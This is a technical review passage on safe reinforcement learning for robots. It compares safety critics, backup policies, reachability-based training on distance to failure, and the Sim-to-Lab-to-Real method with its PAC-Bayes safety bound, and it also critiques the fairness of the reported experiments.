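Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten runs per method. In Navigation 1, Navigation 2 and Maze, a point robot receives its position and must reach a goal without touching an obstacle or wall. In Image Maze, it receives only an image. In Object Extraction, a gripper must lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. A harder version adds another arm that swings back and forth through the workspace.

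The comparison included an ordinary learner that ignores safety and five methods that build safety into the training of a single task policy. One subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation. The other four, which use the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, are a Lagrangian method, a version of it whose penalty weight shrinks over time, a method that subtracts the critic's score from the reward, and SQRL. Every method trained its task policy with the same underlying algorithm, so the results mostly reflect how each one uses the critic.

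The main measure is

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1),

counted from the start of training. The added ones prevent division by zero. A run with 199 successes and 9 violations scores 20, and so does a run with 19 successes and no violations. The measure gives the rate at which a method trades accidents for finished work but hides the number of accidents. It is also unstable when accidents are rare. After 99 successes, the first violation cuts the score from 100 to 50.

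By this measure, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation. The other methods often completed the task about as many times but had many more violations. In Object Extraction, the model-based version had both the most successes and the fewest violations. The model-free version did much worse there, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning is less affected by errors in the critic. With the swinging arm, Recovery RL completed fewer tasks than the best competitor.

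The choice of settings may have helped Recovery RL somewhat. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ and the threshold for their own method and used the same values for the competing methods, although they tuned those methods' penalty weights heavily. The violation counts also cover only the learning phase, so they exclude the staged accidents.

The physical tests used the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms move imprecisely. The robot worked from colour images of 48 by 64 pixels and had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching red plastic obstacles. Recovery RL scored three times as high as the next best method. This comparison covered only the Lagrangian method and the ordinary learner, with three runs each, so it is much weaker evidence than the simulations. Recovery RL also had more successes and fewer violations in a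 second physical task, where the robot had to avoid an invisible zone.

Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time in Object Extraction. Performance dropped sharply without pretraining on recorded accidents. It dropped much less when the critic and backup policy were pretrained but not updated during the task, so they had learned most of what they needed from the recorded accidents. The robot rarely completed the task without action relabelling.

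Recovery RL still performed well in Object Extraction with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, and got markedly worse only with fewer than 1,000. If the smaller set had the same share of failures as the full one, it contained only about 18 failure states. Recovery RL also performed well across a range of thresholds for a fixed γ, whereas the competing methods' performance depended strongly on their penalty weight.

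### When the protection failed

Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the backup policy was already in control when each violation occurred. In Object Extraction, it was in control for over 95% of violations, so the critic had flagged the risk before the blocks toppled. Either the backup policy chose badly or the critic flagged the risk too late for any action to help. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count late flags as errors of the backup policy.

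On the surgical robot, the backup policy was not in control during any of the violations. The critic had scored every action that led to a violation as acceptable, even though the threshold of 0.05 was the lowest in any of the model-free settings. Results for the simulated swinging arm fell in between, with the backup policy active in 55% of violations for the model-free version and 27% for the model-based one.

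These two kinds of failure need different remedies. When the alarm works but the backup policy fails, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor. This could have helped in Object Extraction if the call came early enough, but not with the surgical robot, which never raised an alarm before a collision.

### No formal guarantee

The paper offers no formal safety guarantee, and Thananjeyan and colleagues list one as future work. Their informal argument for safety assumes that the critic's scores are correct and that the backup policy's actions lower them. The first assumption failed when the surgical robot collided. Either assumption may have failed when the blocks toppled, because an alarm that comes too late also means the critic's earlier scores were too low.

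Recovery RL also makes an informal argument about learning. If the shield counts as part of the environment, the task policy is an ordinary learner in a slightly altered environment, and the usual theory of reinforcement learning applies. Any improvement of the task policy there also improves the protected robot in the real environment. The argument assumes that the altered environment stays the same after pretraining. In the algorithm it changes, even within an episode, because the critic and the backup policy keep learning. Freezing both after pretraining would make the assumption true but still would not limit the number of crashes. The test without online updates suggests that freezing them would reduce performance relatively little.

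Thananjeyan and colleagues add that Recovery RL would have theoretical properties like those of earlier shields based on reachability analysis if it had a known model and a safe set that allows for the worst case. However, it was designed to work without either.

### SQRL: choosing again instead of recovering

When SQRL's critic rejects an action, the task policy draws more actions from its own distribution to find acceptable ones. If none is acceptable, the robot takes the least risky action drawn. This avoids training a backup policy, but the replacement must be an action the task policy might have proposed anyway. If the policy almost always drives forward at full speed, even many draws may not include a command to reverse.

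Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation or a slow version of the task. The robot then moves to the real task with the critic filtering its actions, while a Lagrangian penalty discourages the task policy from proposing risky ones. A critic trained on data from a clumsy early policy would assign high risk even to careful steps, because blunders tend to follow them. They therefore train the critic on recent runs in which the filter was already active.

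All the tests were run in simulation. In one, an agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or walk around them. It took the detour at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2. While learning, it fell into the lava in about 1% of attempts. A four-legged robot that had learned to run at 0.3 m/s fell about 5% of the time while learning to run at 0.4 m/s, roughly a third as often as without the filter. A robot hand learning to turn a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but an ordinary learner that dropped it more often ended up better at the task.

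Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that every policy the robot tries while learning the new task stays within the risk threshold, under four assumptions:

- The critic's estimate is exact for every state and action the robot has experienced.
- Any action that can lead directly into a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The pretraining data cover everything the robot meets in the new task.
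- Every state that is not yet a failure offers an action that can lead to another such state.

They say their experiments do not rely on these assumptions. The last assumption fails for any machine with momentum, such as the cart an instant before it hits the wall.

### Conservative Safety Critics: overestimating the danger

A critic may give a low risk score to a dangerous action that is missing from its training data. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, counter this by training the critic to overestimate risk. They add a training term that raises the scores of actions the current policy would choose and lowers the scores of actions in the recorded data. Actions that the policy would choose but that are missing from the data therefore get higher scores than the risk equation alone would give them. The robot samples up to 100 actions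 and, if none scores below the threshold, takes the one with the lowest score.

The threshold adjusts itself to the robot's record. With χ as the permitted probability of failure per episode and F as the average number of failures per episode in the previous round of training, the threshold is

(1 − γ)(χ − F).

For γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and F = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If the robot's recent failure rate exceeds χ, the threshold drops below zero and the robot always takes the least risky of the actions it has sampled.

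Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, each update produces a policy whose chance of failure is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of runs, Δ is the amount by which the critic overestimates danger, and δ limits how far one update may change the policy. ε is the largest average change in risk that the new policy's choice of action can cause in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the final term is about 1,400 times ε. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is tiny or Δ is large enough to offset the final term.

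In simulated driving, pushing and walking tasks, this method reduced the failure rate during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. It needs no staged accidents, but the robot has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything. Failures occurred even with χ set to zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory does not fully account for. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

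An appendix to *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares both kinds of critic with the true safety value for a double integrator, a mass that a controller pushes along a line, like the cart. SQRL's critic identified most of the safe states correctly, but this depended heavily on the choice of threshold. The training rule of Conservative Safety Critics guarantees only that the critic overestimates danger on average, so it can still underestimate the danger of a particular state.

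### What later work changed

Recovery RL's critic learns the dangers of one robot in one condition. If a motor weakens or a joint wears out, the same command can have a different result. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), by a team that overlaps with Recovery RL's, trains the critic on data from many versions of a robot. It uses meta-learning to look for a starting point from which the critic can adjust to a new version after a few updates. The dataset from the new version can be 10 to 100 times smaller than the data from the old ones. In simulations, including one of a running robot with disabled joints, this cut violations by up to half while task performance held steady.

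*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, January 2026) changed both the critic and the backup policy. It starts with a task policy learned from demonstrations and improves it by trial and error. The critic uses a learned model of the robot's surroundings to simulate the next few steps and adds up the predicted failures. The backup policy learns from demonstrations of escapes from near-failures. Because failure data are scarce, the critic and backup policy stay fixed while the robot practises, unlike in Recovery RL.

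When Li and colleagues put Recovery RL's critic into their system, failed episodes increased in all four simulated tasks. In a task with a rolling ball, failures rose by 92%, from 879 to 1,687 per million steps of practice. The smallest increase, 14%, was well within the variation between runs. Replacing the backup policy with a planner also led to more failures in every task. Planning had worked better in Object Extraction, but there the policy it was compared with had learned only from the critic's scores, without demonstrations of recovery.

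In tests on a real Franka arm, the full system had 73% fewer failures on average than the same learning method without protection. The tests covered three tasks, with 50 training episodes for each.

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, address the surgical robot's kind of error, where the critic is wrong without any sign of it. Their critic learns from the same risk equation but also estimates its uncertainty, based on how well the training data support its score. The backup policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty is high. In one check, the uncertainty fell steadily as they added recorded runs from a particular failure region.

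In the main physical test, a robot had to plug a USB connector into a slot on a circuit board without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas. Each method trained in three sessions of three hours. The new system averaged 15 unsafe events per session, compared with 35 for an SQRL-style critic connected to the same backup policy. It also succeeded in 83% of final trials, compared with 68% for the SQRL-style critic. With the uncertainty check switched off, the new system averaged 32 unsafe events, so nearly all of the reduction came from that check.

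The results were less clear when Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Their critic, which can report weak evidence, detected 57% of the unsafe runs, hardly more than the SQRL-style critic's 51%. The larger gain was in false alarms, which occurred in 9% of safe runs, compared with 35% for the SQRL-style critic. Shithil and Liu state that the system gives no formal guarantee against violations.

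Both 2026 systems also omit action relabelling. They train the task policy on the actions the robot executed, and the policy still learns the task. Both begin with demonstrations, which may explain why they avoid the collapse that Thananjeyan and colleagues saw in Object Extraction without relabelling.

Relabelling can do harm with some learning algorithms. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out that it suits algorithms that can learn from any policy's data, such as the one in Recovery RL, but biases the updates in algorithms that assume the current policy chose every action. They applied the relabelling rule to an algorithm of the second kind, with a hand-specified safe region and a fixed backup policy in place of Recovery RL's learned parts.

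On a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, this adaptation cut falls during training from about 17,500 to 1,750 but also substantially reduced reward. On another simulated four-legged robot, the backup policy completed only 70% to 91% of its recoveries, and the robot fell about 52,000 times with the adaptation, compared with 38,000 times with no protection. These results are only weak evidence about Recovery RL as published, but they show that a robot can fall more often with an unreliable backup policy than with none.

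In all these systems, the failure signal is 0 until the moment of failure, so a near miss is recorded the same way as a comfortable pass. Sim-to-Lab-to-Real instead trains its critic on the distance to failure, and tests it directly against one trained on the failure signal.

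## Sim-to-Lab-to-Real: a shield trained on distance to failure

A simulator can compute the distance to the nearest obstacle at every step. Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) used this distance in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* to train the safety critic and backup policy of a robot that navigates rooms by camera.

### Three stages, two of them simulated

In the *Sim* stage, the robot practises in many randomised rooms, where crashes do no harm. In the *Lab* stage, it keeps learning in rooms that resemble the ones it will work in, and the shield checks every action. In the *Real* stage, it stops learning and works in rooms it has not seen.

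The Lab is modeled on engineering practice, where companies try out cars on test tracks and robots in mock warehouses before releasing them. In the experiments, however, the Lab was a second simulation, so all the crashes counted during training were simulated and no physical robot was trained. The system's guarantee for unseen rooms is reasonably tight only with at least a few hundred Lab rooms, more than a university group can furnish. For the furnished rooms, Lab training used a set of 1,000 rooms and took 3 million steps at ten steps per second, or about 83 hours of driving. Hsu and colleagues expect that companies with large test sites could run a physical Lab.

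Sim-to-Lab-to-Real uses two kinds of room. The plain rooms measure 2 by 2 metres and contain boxes and cylinders, and the robot is a point that must reach a green door. The furnished rooms contain realistic 3D models of chairs, cabinets and tables, with random textures on the walls and floor. There the robot is a disc with a radius of 25 centimetres, about the size of the four-legged robot used in the Real stage. It receives colour images and the distance and direction to its goal, but no map or depth measurements.

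The backup policy cannot stop the robot, so it has to steer away from obstacles while driving forward at 0.2 to 0.5 m/s and turning at up to 1 radian per second. The task policy drives at 0.5 to 1 m/s. At 0.2 m/s, the backup policy's tightest turn has a radius of 20 centimetres. A robot that faces a wall head-on therefore needs about 20 centimetres of clearance to turn away, while a robot driving parallel to the wall needs almost none. This is why the critic has to predict how close the robot will come to the wall.

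### The discounted safety equation

The safety margin g is here minus the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres, so it is positive only when the robot overlaps with something. The version of the reachability value V that scores an action a in state s satisfies

Q(s, a) = max( g(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ),

where s′ is the next state and a′ the next action. The worst margin from now on is either the present one or the worst that follows, and the minimum assumes that the robot always picks the safest action afterwards.

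Reinforcement learning normally solves such equations by starting with arbitrary scores, then repeatedly computing the right-hand side from them and moving the left-hand side towards the result. This doesn't work reliably here because the equation has many wrong solutions. Suppose an untrained critic gives every action a score of +1, and no margin ever exceeds +1. The right-hand side is then also +1 everywhere, so the critic never changes, even in an empty room.

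Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem by mixing in some of the present margin:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · max( g(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ).

*λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ, the episode ends immediately and only the present margin counts. Otherwise, the original equation applies.

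The extra term makes the updates converge. Taking the minimum or the maximum cannot increase the largest difference between two critics, and multiplying by γ shrinks it. This makes the update a *contraction*, so it has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. About 10 full rounds of updates are enough to reduce any initial error to a tenth at γ = 0.8, but this can take about 2,300 rounds at γ = 0.999.

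Fisac and colleagues compared the scores learned this way with exact and numerical solutions of small problems. They then learned safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, far more than grid-based methods can handle.

### A worked example

Discounting also changes the scores. Suppose a robot is 60 centimetres from an obstacle and proposes an action after which even the best control leads to a crash. Over the next three steps, it is 30 centimetres away, then 10, and then overlaps the obstacle by 5. The real robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step, but larger steps keep the example short.

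The scores are calculated backwards from the crash. The episode ends there, so the last score is the margin itself, +0.05. With γ = 0.8, the score one step earlier is 0.2 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.05 = +0.02. The score before that is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.8 × 0.02 = −0.044, and the first score is −0.155. The last column shows the scores from a critic trained on whether a crash occurred, also with γ = 0.8.

| Step | Margin g | Score without discounting | Score at γ = 0.8 | Score at γ = 0.99 | Crash-based score at γ = 0.8 |
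|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | +0.05 | −0.155 | +0.039 | 0.51 |
| 2 | −0.3 | +0.05 | −0.044 | +0.045 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.049 | 0.80 |
| 4 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1 |

Without discounting, every step scores +0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0 rejects the first action. At γ = 0.8, the same shield doesn't reject an action until the third step. Lowering the threshold to −0.05 makes it reject the second action, but that is still too late, because only a different first action could have prevented this crash. At γ = 0.99, all four scores are positive again, so the shield rejects the first action.

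A discounted score averages the worst margin with milder ones, so it can never be higher than the undiscounted score. Even a perfectly trained critic therefore underestimates danger when γ is below 1. At ten steps per second, a crash one second ahead has a weight of 11% at γ = 0.8, 90% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.999. Hsu and colleagues start at 0.8, where learning is fast and stable, and gradually raise γ to 0.999 for the plain rooms and 0.99 for the furnished ones.

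Sim-to-Lab-to-Real also sets the threshold below 0, at −0.05 during training, to allow for the remaining effect of discounting, errors in the critic and a suboptimal backup policy. But a low threshold can't replace a high γ. To reject the first action in the example at γ = 0.8, the threshold would have to be below −0.155. A robot driving safely along a wall at a constant distance of 15 centimetres scores −0.15 at any γ, so the shield would interfere with this safe driving too.

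Researchers have since looked for equations that avoid this compromise. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted equations change what the score means. It proposes an equation whose updates still converge and whose zero line, the boundary between safe and unsafe states, matches the one given by exact reachability analysis.

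Chen and colleagues address slow learning. In the equation above, each update passes information about a crash back by only one step, and it relies on the critic's own estimate of the next state, which is poor early in training. Their method takes the worst margin over a random number of recorded steps and includes the critic's estimate of what follows only some of the time. It has one setting for keeping the updates stable and another for how far ahead the critic's estimates extend, whereas γ controls both. They tested the method on a Unitree G1 humanoid, in simulation and on hardware, with critics that evaluate a given walking policy instead of the best possible one. These critics estimated both the safety boundary and the size of the margin more accurately than critics trained with the discounted equation and γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99.

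### What a near miss teaches

The crash-based scores in the table also rise towards the accident, so both kinds of critic can learn from a crash. But if the robot comes within 10 centimetres of the obstacle and then turns away, a distance-based critic learns that the approach led to a worst margin of −0.1, while a crash-based critic receives only zeros.

A distance-based threshold also has a physical meaning that a crash-based one lacks. With γ close to 1, a score of −0.1 means that the robot will come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle, so a designer can choose the threshold as a clearance in metres.

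Hsu and colleagues mapped the scores of both critics across example rooms for a robot facing a fixed direction. The distance-based scores rose gradually towards the obstacles and marked a thick band around them as unsafe. The crash-based scores jumped from low to high close to the obstacles, and the critic missed many unsafe places. A shield using the crash-based critic would leave the robot little room to steer away. The choice of γ may explain part of this contrast, since Thananjeyan and colleagues found that their crash-based scores rose more gradually as γ increased.

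Hsu and colleagues argue that training on distance does not depend on experiencing failures. Their experiments do not test this, because the robot crashed freely throughout the Sim stage. Unlike Recovery RL, the method also needs a measured distance to failure at every training step. A simulator provides this automatically, and the finished robot doesn't need it because its critic works from images. In a physical Lab, however, someone would have to install sensors or map every room. For a task such as lifting a block without toppling its neighbours, the designer would first have to decide how to define distance to failure.

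### Training both policies at once

At the start of the Sim stage, the critic's scores are arbitrary and the backup policy is untrained, so a shield built from them would replace good actions with bad ones. But if the shield stayed off until the end, the task policy would learn to drive without it and might rely on actions that the shield later blocks. Hsu and colleagues therefore introduce the shield gradually, using two probabilities.

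The first, ρ, is the probability that the backup policy picks the action instead of the task policy. It starts at 1 in the plain rooms and falls towards 0. The other, ε, is the probability that the shield is active at a given step. It starts at 0 and rises towards 1. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. With probability ρ, the backup policy proposes an action. Otherwise, the task policy does.
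2. With probability ε, the shield checks the proposal, and if the critic's score exceeds the threshold, it substitutes the backup policy's action.
3. The robot executes the result, and a shared memory stores the images, the proposed and executed actions, and the reward.
4. At regular intervals, both policies train on random samples from this memory. The task policy learns from the proposed actions (action relabelling) and the backup policy from the executed ones.

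In the plain rooms, ρ halves every 25,000 steps, and the probability that the shield is off halves every 50,000. After 100,000 of the 500,000 steps, the backup policy picks about 6% of the actions and the shield is active 75% of the time. By the end, the task policy proposes nearly every action and the shield checks it, as in the Lab. In the furnished rooms, where training takes 4 million steps, ρ starts at 0.5 and halves every 500,000 steps.

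Holding either probability constant made the results worse. The robot crashed much more often in Sim when the backup policy proposed no actions or the shield was always off. Without the shield, crashes continued at a steady rate and the success rate fluctuated widely. Letting the backup policy propose every action, or keeping the shield on from the start, halved the number of crashes compared with the gradual schedule, but the robot then explored only a small, safe part of each room. In the plain rooms, it rarely learned the task when the backup policy proposed every action. Keeping the shield on throughout did little harm there but slowed progress in the furnished rooms. Crashes in Sim do no damage, so Hsu and colleagues accept more of them in exchange for better exploration.

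The task policy also receives a random code, a list of 20 or 30 numbers that stays the same for a whole episode. During Sim, the policy receives a bonus if a separate network can predict the code from the robot's observations, which encourages it to take a different route for each code. In the Lab, the weights of both policies stay fixed, and training changes only how often each kind of code is drawn. The guarantee for unseen rooms depends on this restriction, but the backup policy must therefore rely in the Lab on what it learned in Sim.

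### Crashes in the Lab

Hsu and colleagues compared their system with SQRL, Recovery RL and several methods without a shield in five Lab settings. They trained each method five times in the plain rooms and three times in the furnished ones, and counted crashes per training episode. They then tested the trained robots in new simulated rooms of the same kind. The table shows the reported reductions in crashes relative to the earlier methods.

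| Lab setting | Change from Sim | Fewer crashes in Lab training | Fewer crashes in new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rooms | None | 77% | 38% |
| Plain rooms, faster robot | Higher minimum speed and turning rate | 4% | 26% |
| Plain rooms, fixed final heading | Robot must arrive facing a given direction | 76% | 54% |
| Furnished rooms, more crowded | Six pieces of furniture instead of five, with smaller gaps | 62% | 34% |
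| Furnished rooms, realistic layouts | Professionally designed rooms | 23% | 28% |

The advantage almost disappeared during training with the faster robot, probably because the critic and backup policy had learned in Sim, where the robot could move more slowly, and no longer matched how it moved. A new final heading changes only the task, so what the backup policy had learned about avoiding obstacles still applied.

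In new rooms with realistic layouts, the shielded robot still collided in 20.6% of runs, compared with 28.7% for SQRL, the strongest of the earlier methods. The shield therefore gave far less protection than a known model can provide. Hsu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to narrow gaps, a wide robot and complicated images, which made the backup policy hard to train.

Subtracting points for crashes did not significantly reduce crashes. This differs from the result in the benchmark cited by Massiani and colleagues, but the size of the penalty affects any such test.

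### What each stage contributes

Hsu and colleagues tested the effect of skipping Sim and starting directly in the Lab, using a simpler version of the system without the random codes. Crashes during Lab training rose by 60%, 11% and 65% in the three plain-room settings. The smallest increase was again with the faster robot, where practice in Sim had prepared the backup policy least well.

Skipping Lab training instead raised the share of failed or unfinished runs in new rooms by 16%, 8% and 14%. The 16% increase came from the setting where Lab rooms are generated the same way as Sim rooms, so the robot had no new conditions to adapt to. Lab training probably helped there by giving the robot extra practice and more rooms, 1,000 compared with 100 in Sim.

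Without the bonus for varied routes, the robot took nearly the same route for every code. It had the fewest crashes in Lab training but the most unsuccessful runs in new rooms. In the furnished rooms, unshielded robots with random codes did worse than unshielded robots without them, possibly because frequent crashes cut short their attempts at new routes. Giving the backup policy a random code as well made Sim training harder and brought no improvement.

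### Choosing the threshold

In the plain rooms, robots with a shield threshold of 0 crashed more often during training than those with −0.05 or −0.10. They also did worst in new rooms, even though the shield had interfered with them least. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a lenient shield lets the task policy learn aggressive driving.

In the realistic rooms, they varied the threshold after training:

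| Threshold | Robot should keep at least | Successful runs in new rooms |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 5 cm away | 67.8% |
| −0.10 | 10 cm away | 78.6% |
| −0.15 | 15 cm away | 76.2% |

The decline at −0.15 shows that more caution can be less safe when the backup policy is imperfect. In one run, the robot avoided the first obstacle, but the backup policy then steered it away from the goal, probably because the policy evaluated the space there as too tight. This took the robot close to a wall, and the backup policy could not get it out.

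SQRL succeeded in 71.2% of runs in the same kind of room. The new system does better than SQRL with a threshold of −0.10 but worse with −0.05, so moving the threshold by 5 centimetres changes the success rate more than switching between the two methods.

Hsu and colleagues tested the finished system on a Ghost Spirit, a four-legged robot with a front camera, in ten real rooms at Princeton University. In one room, a threshold of −0.10 made the system too cautious. The backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre, and all three runs ended without a collision but without reaching the goal. The critic may have treated a cluttered row of desks in the upper half of the image as a nearby obstacle. With the threshold at −0.05, the robot reached the goal in the same room.

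No single threshold suited every room, although it is measured as a distance. Hsu and colleagues suggest that future robots could adjust it after a short time in a new place. Before relaxing the threshold, the robot would need to tell a false alarm from a real one, and a run that makes no progress could result from either.

### Is the comparison fair to Recovery RL?

In these experiments, SQRL and Recovery RL share a critic that assumes the robot will always take the safest available action from then on. The published risk equation, used in Recovery RL and the SQRL of Srinivasan and colleagues, instead uses the action that the protected robot would actually take. If the backup policy still performs poorly, the changed assumption lowers the risk scores and the shield intervenes later, which could explain some of the thin unsafe regions on the maps. The distance-based critic makes the same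 assumption, however, so the change makes the two failure signals easier to compare.

Pretraining is harder to judge because Hsu and colleagues do not explain how they prepared the critic in their version of Recovery RL. Thananjeyan and colleagues' original design depends on recordings of staged accidents, but Hsu and colleagues describe no such recordings. Their published code has separate Sim and Lab runs for the baseline that ignores safety, so the other baselines probably went through both stages too. If so, Recovery RL's critic trained on many crashes in Sim, which could make up for the missing recordings.

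If the comparison system started in the Lab without any preparation, the new system's reported advantage is too large. The tests without Sim show roughly by how much. Adding 60% to the new system's crashes in the plain rooms would reduce its advantage from 77% to about 63%. With the faster robot, adding 11% would turn its 4% advantage into a small disadvantage.

The earlier methods' settings are also uncertain, because Hsu and colleagues list γ, the threshold and the network sizes only for their own system. Crash-based critics depend heavily on these choices, as the double-integrator test in *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* showed for SQRL's threshold.

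The main system also has random codes, which the versions of SQRL and Recovery RL lack. Hsu and colleagues found that these codes improved results in new rooms even with the same shield, so they may account for part of the system's advantage there. The version without codes is the closest match to Recovery RL, because each has one task policy, one backup policy and one critic.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for distance to failure as a training signal than for a ranking of the published systems. The large reductions in three of the five settings, together with the maps, make it likely that distance helps when a simulator can supply it. The experiments don't show how Recovery RL would have done in these rooms with its own critic, its staged accidents and parameters chosen for the task.

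## The Sim-to-Lab-to-Real guarantee for rooms the robot has not seen

The shielded robot in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real still collided in about a fifth of its runs in new simulated rooms with realistic layouts. Anyone who wants to put such a robot in a home needs to know how often it will collide there. Before deployment, Hsu and colleagues therefore calculate a lower limit on how often the robot will stay safe in rooms it has never seen.

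Hsu and colleagues' safety certificate is statistical and puts an upper limit on the average failure rate over many rooms. It comes from PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which bounds how much worse a learned system may do on new data than on its training data. Majumdar, Farid and Sonar had already adapted the theory to robot control, but without a shield. Wang and colleagues use the term "safety certificate" differently, for a function that proves every state in a set safe. Such a proof needs a model of the room, which a robot that navigates by camera does not have.

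### The PAC-Bayes bound

Hsu and colleagues score each run 0 or 1. For success, a run scores 1 if the robot reaches its goal without a collision. For safety, it scores 1 if the robot avoids collisions for the whole run, which lasts at most 20 seconds. The score's fixed maximum matters because most PAC-Bayes results assume a cap on the loss, as *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) explains.

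Suppose the N Lab rooms are independent random draws from the same collection of rooms that the robot will later work in. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true average ≥ training average − √[ (KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) ].

The training average is the robot's mean score in the N Lab rooms, and the true average is its mean score over the whole collection of rooms, including those it has never seen. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Lab training has changed the robot's range of behaviour. δ, which Hsu and colleagues set to 0.01, is the accepted probability that the Lab rooms are by chance so unrepresentative that the inequality is false.

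The square-root term is subtracted because the robot may do better in rooms where it has practised than in new ones. With δ = 0.01 and KL = 0, the term is about 0.195 for 100 rooms and 0.066 for 1,000. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises the confidence from 99% to 99.99% but increases the term for 1,000 rooms only to 0.082.

### Why the bound needs a distribution over policies

The bound applies to a robot that draws its policy at random for each run. In Sim-to-Lab-to-Real, the robot does this by drawing a random code of 20 or 30 numbers. At the end of the Sim stage, each number in the code follows a bell curve centred on zero, and these curves form the *prior*. Lab training shifts the curves and changes their widths to give the *posterior*, from which the finished robot draws its codes.

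Moving one curve by one standard deviation, without changing its width, adds 0.5 to KL. Moving all 20 this far adds 10, which raises the deduction for 1,000 rooms from 0.066 to 0.097. Shrinking all 20 to a hundredth of their original width, without moving their centres, raises KL to about 82 and the deduction to 0.21. A single fixed policy corresponds to curves with zero width, which makes KL infinite and the bound useless.

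The prior must also be fixed before Lab training. Otherwise the designer could use the finished posterior as the prior, which would make KL zero. A robot that had memorised a safe route through each of 1,000 Lab rooms would then have a training average of 1 and a bound of 0.934, although it might crash in every new room. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), a review, requires the prior to be chosen independently of the observed data. The Sim stage meets this condition by using separate rooms. Those rooms need not resemble the real ones, because a badly chosen prior lowers the bound but does not make it false.

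During Lab training, the robot maximises its reward minus a weighted penalty for KL. With 500 crowded furnished rooms, weights of 1, 2 and 5 gave success bounds of 0.512, 0.578 and 0.557. A weak penalty lets KL grow, while a strong one keeps the robot from adapting to the new rooms.

### What more Lab rooms buy

Hsu and colleagues measured the training average by running 1,000 random codes in every Lab room. For 1,000 rooms, that is a million runs, or up to about 5,600 hours of driving, which is practical only in a simulator. A further correction accounts for the limited number of codes, and a sharper version of the theorem makes the deduction smaller.

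The table shows their safety bounds alongside the results of simulated tests in new rooms of the same kind.

| Lab rooms | Plain rooms: bound | Plain rooms: test | Crowded furnished rooms: bound | Crowded furnished rooms: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.793 | 0.954 | 0.412 | 0.583 |
| 500 | – | – | 0.579 | 0.671 |
| 1,000 | 0.911 | 0.954 | 0.630 | 0.709 |
| 2,000 | 0.917 | 0.954 | – | – |

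In the plain rooms, the robot was about as safe after training in 100 rooms as in 2,000. The additional rooms only brought the bound closer to the robot's actual performance, and most of that improvement came within the first 1,000 rooms. In the crowded rooms, training in more rooms also made the robot safer.

### Results in realistic rooms

Hsu and colleagues used 1,000 Lab rooms for the realistic layouts. They then tested three systems on the four-legged robot, with three runs each in ten real rooms. One was the unshielded PAC-Bayes system, which has random codes but no backup policy. Another was SQRL, which has a safety critic but no guarantee.

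| | Shielded PAC-Bayes | Unshielded PAC-Bayes | SQRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: bound | 0.708 | 0.304 | none |
| Safety: simulated test | 0.794 | 0.367 | 0.713 |
| Safety: real robot | 0.867 (26 of 30) | 0.433 (13 of 30) | 0.667 (20 of 30) |
| Success: bound | 0.701 | 0.297 | none |
| Success: simulated test | 0.786 | 0.366 | 0.712 |
| Success: real robot | 0.767 (23 of 30) | 0.433 (13 of 30) | 0.667 (20 of 30) |

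One passage in the paper gives 0.794 and 0.786 as the bounds, but these are the simulated test results.

The shield raised the safety bound by 40 percentage points in these rooms. It raised the bound only from 0.815 to 0.835 in the plain rooms with the faster robot, the setting where it also prevented the fewest crashes during Lab training.

On the real robot, the shielded system collided in four runs and failed to finish three others. All three unfinished runs were in the room where the backup policy kept turning the robot away from the centre. They explain the gap of ten percentage points between the system's safety and success rates on the robot, compared with less than one point in simulation.

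Thirty runs are too few to establish that the shielded system is safer than SQRL. The shielded system was safe in 26 of 30 runs (95% confidence interval about 0.70 to 0.95), and SQRL was safe in 20 of 30 (about 0.49 to 0.81). If the two systems were equally safe, a gap of six or more runs in either direction would occur about one time in eight. The advantage over the unshielded system is much clearer, since that system was safe in only 13 of 30 runs and its interval ends at about 0.61.

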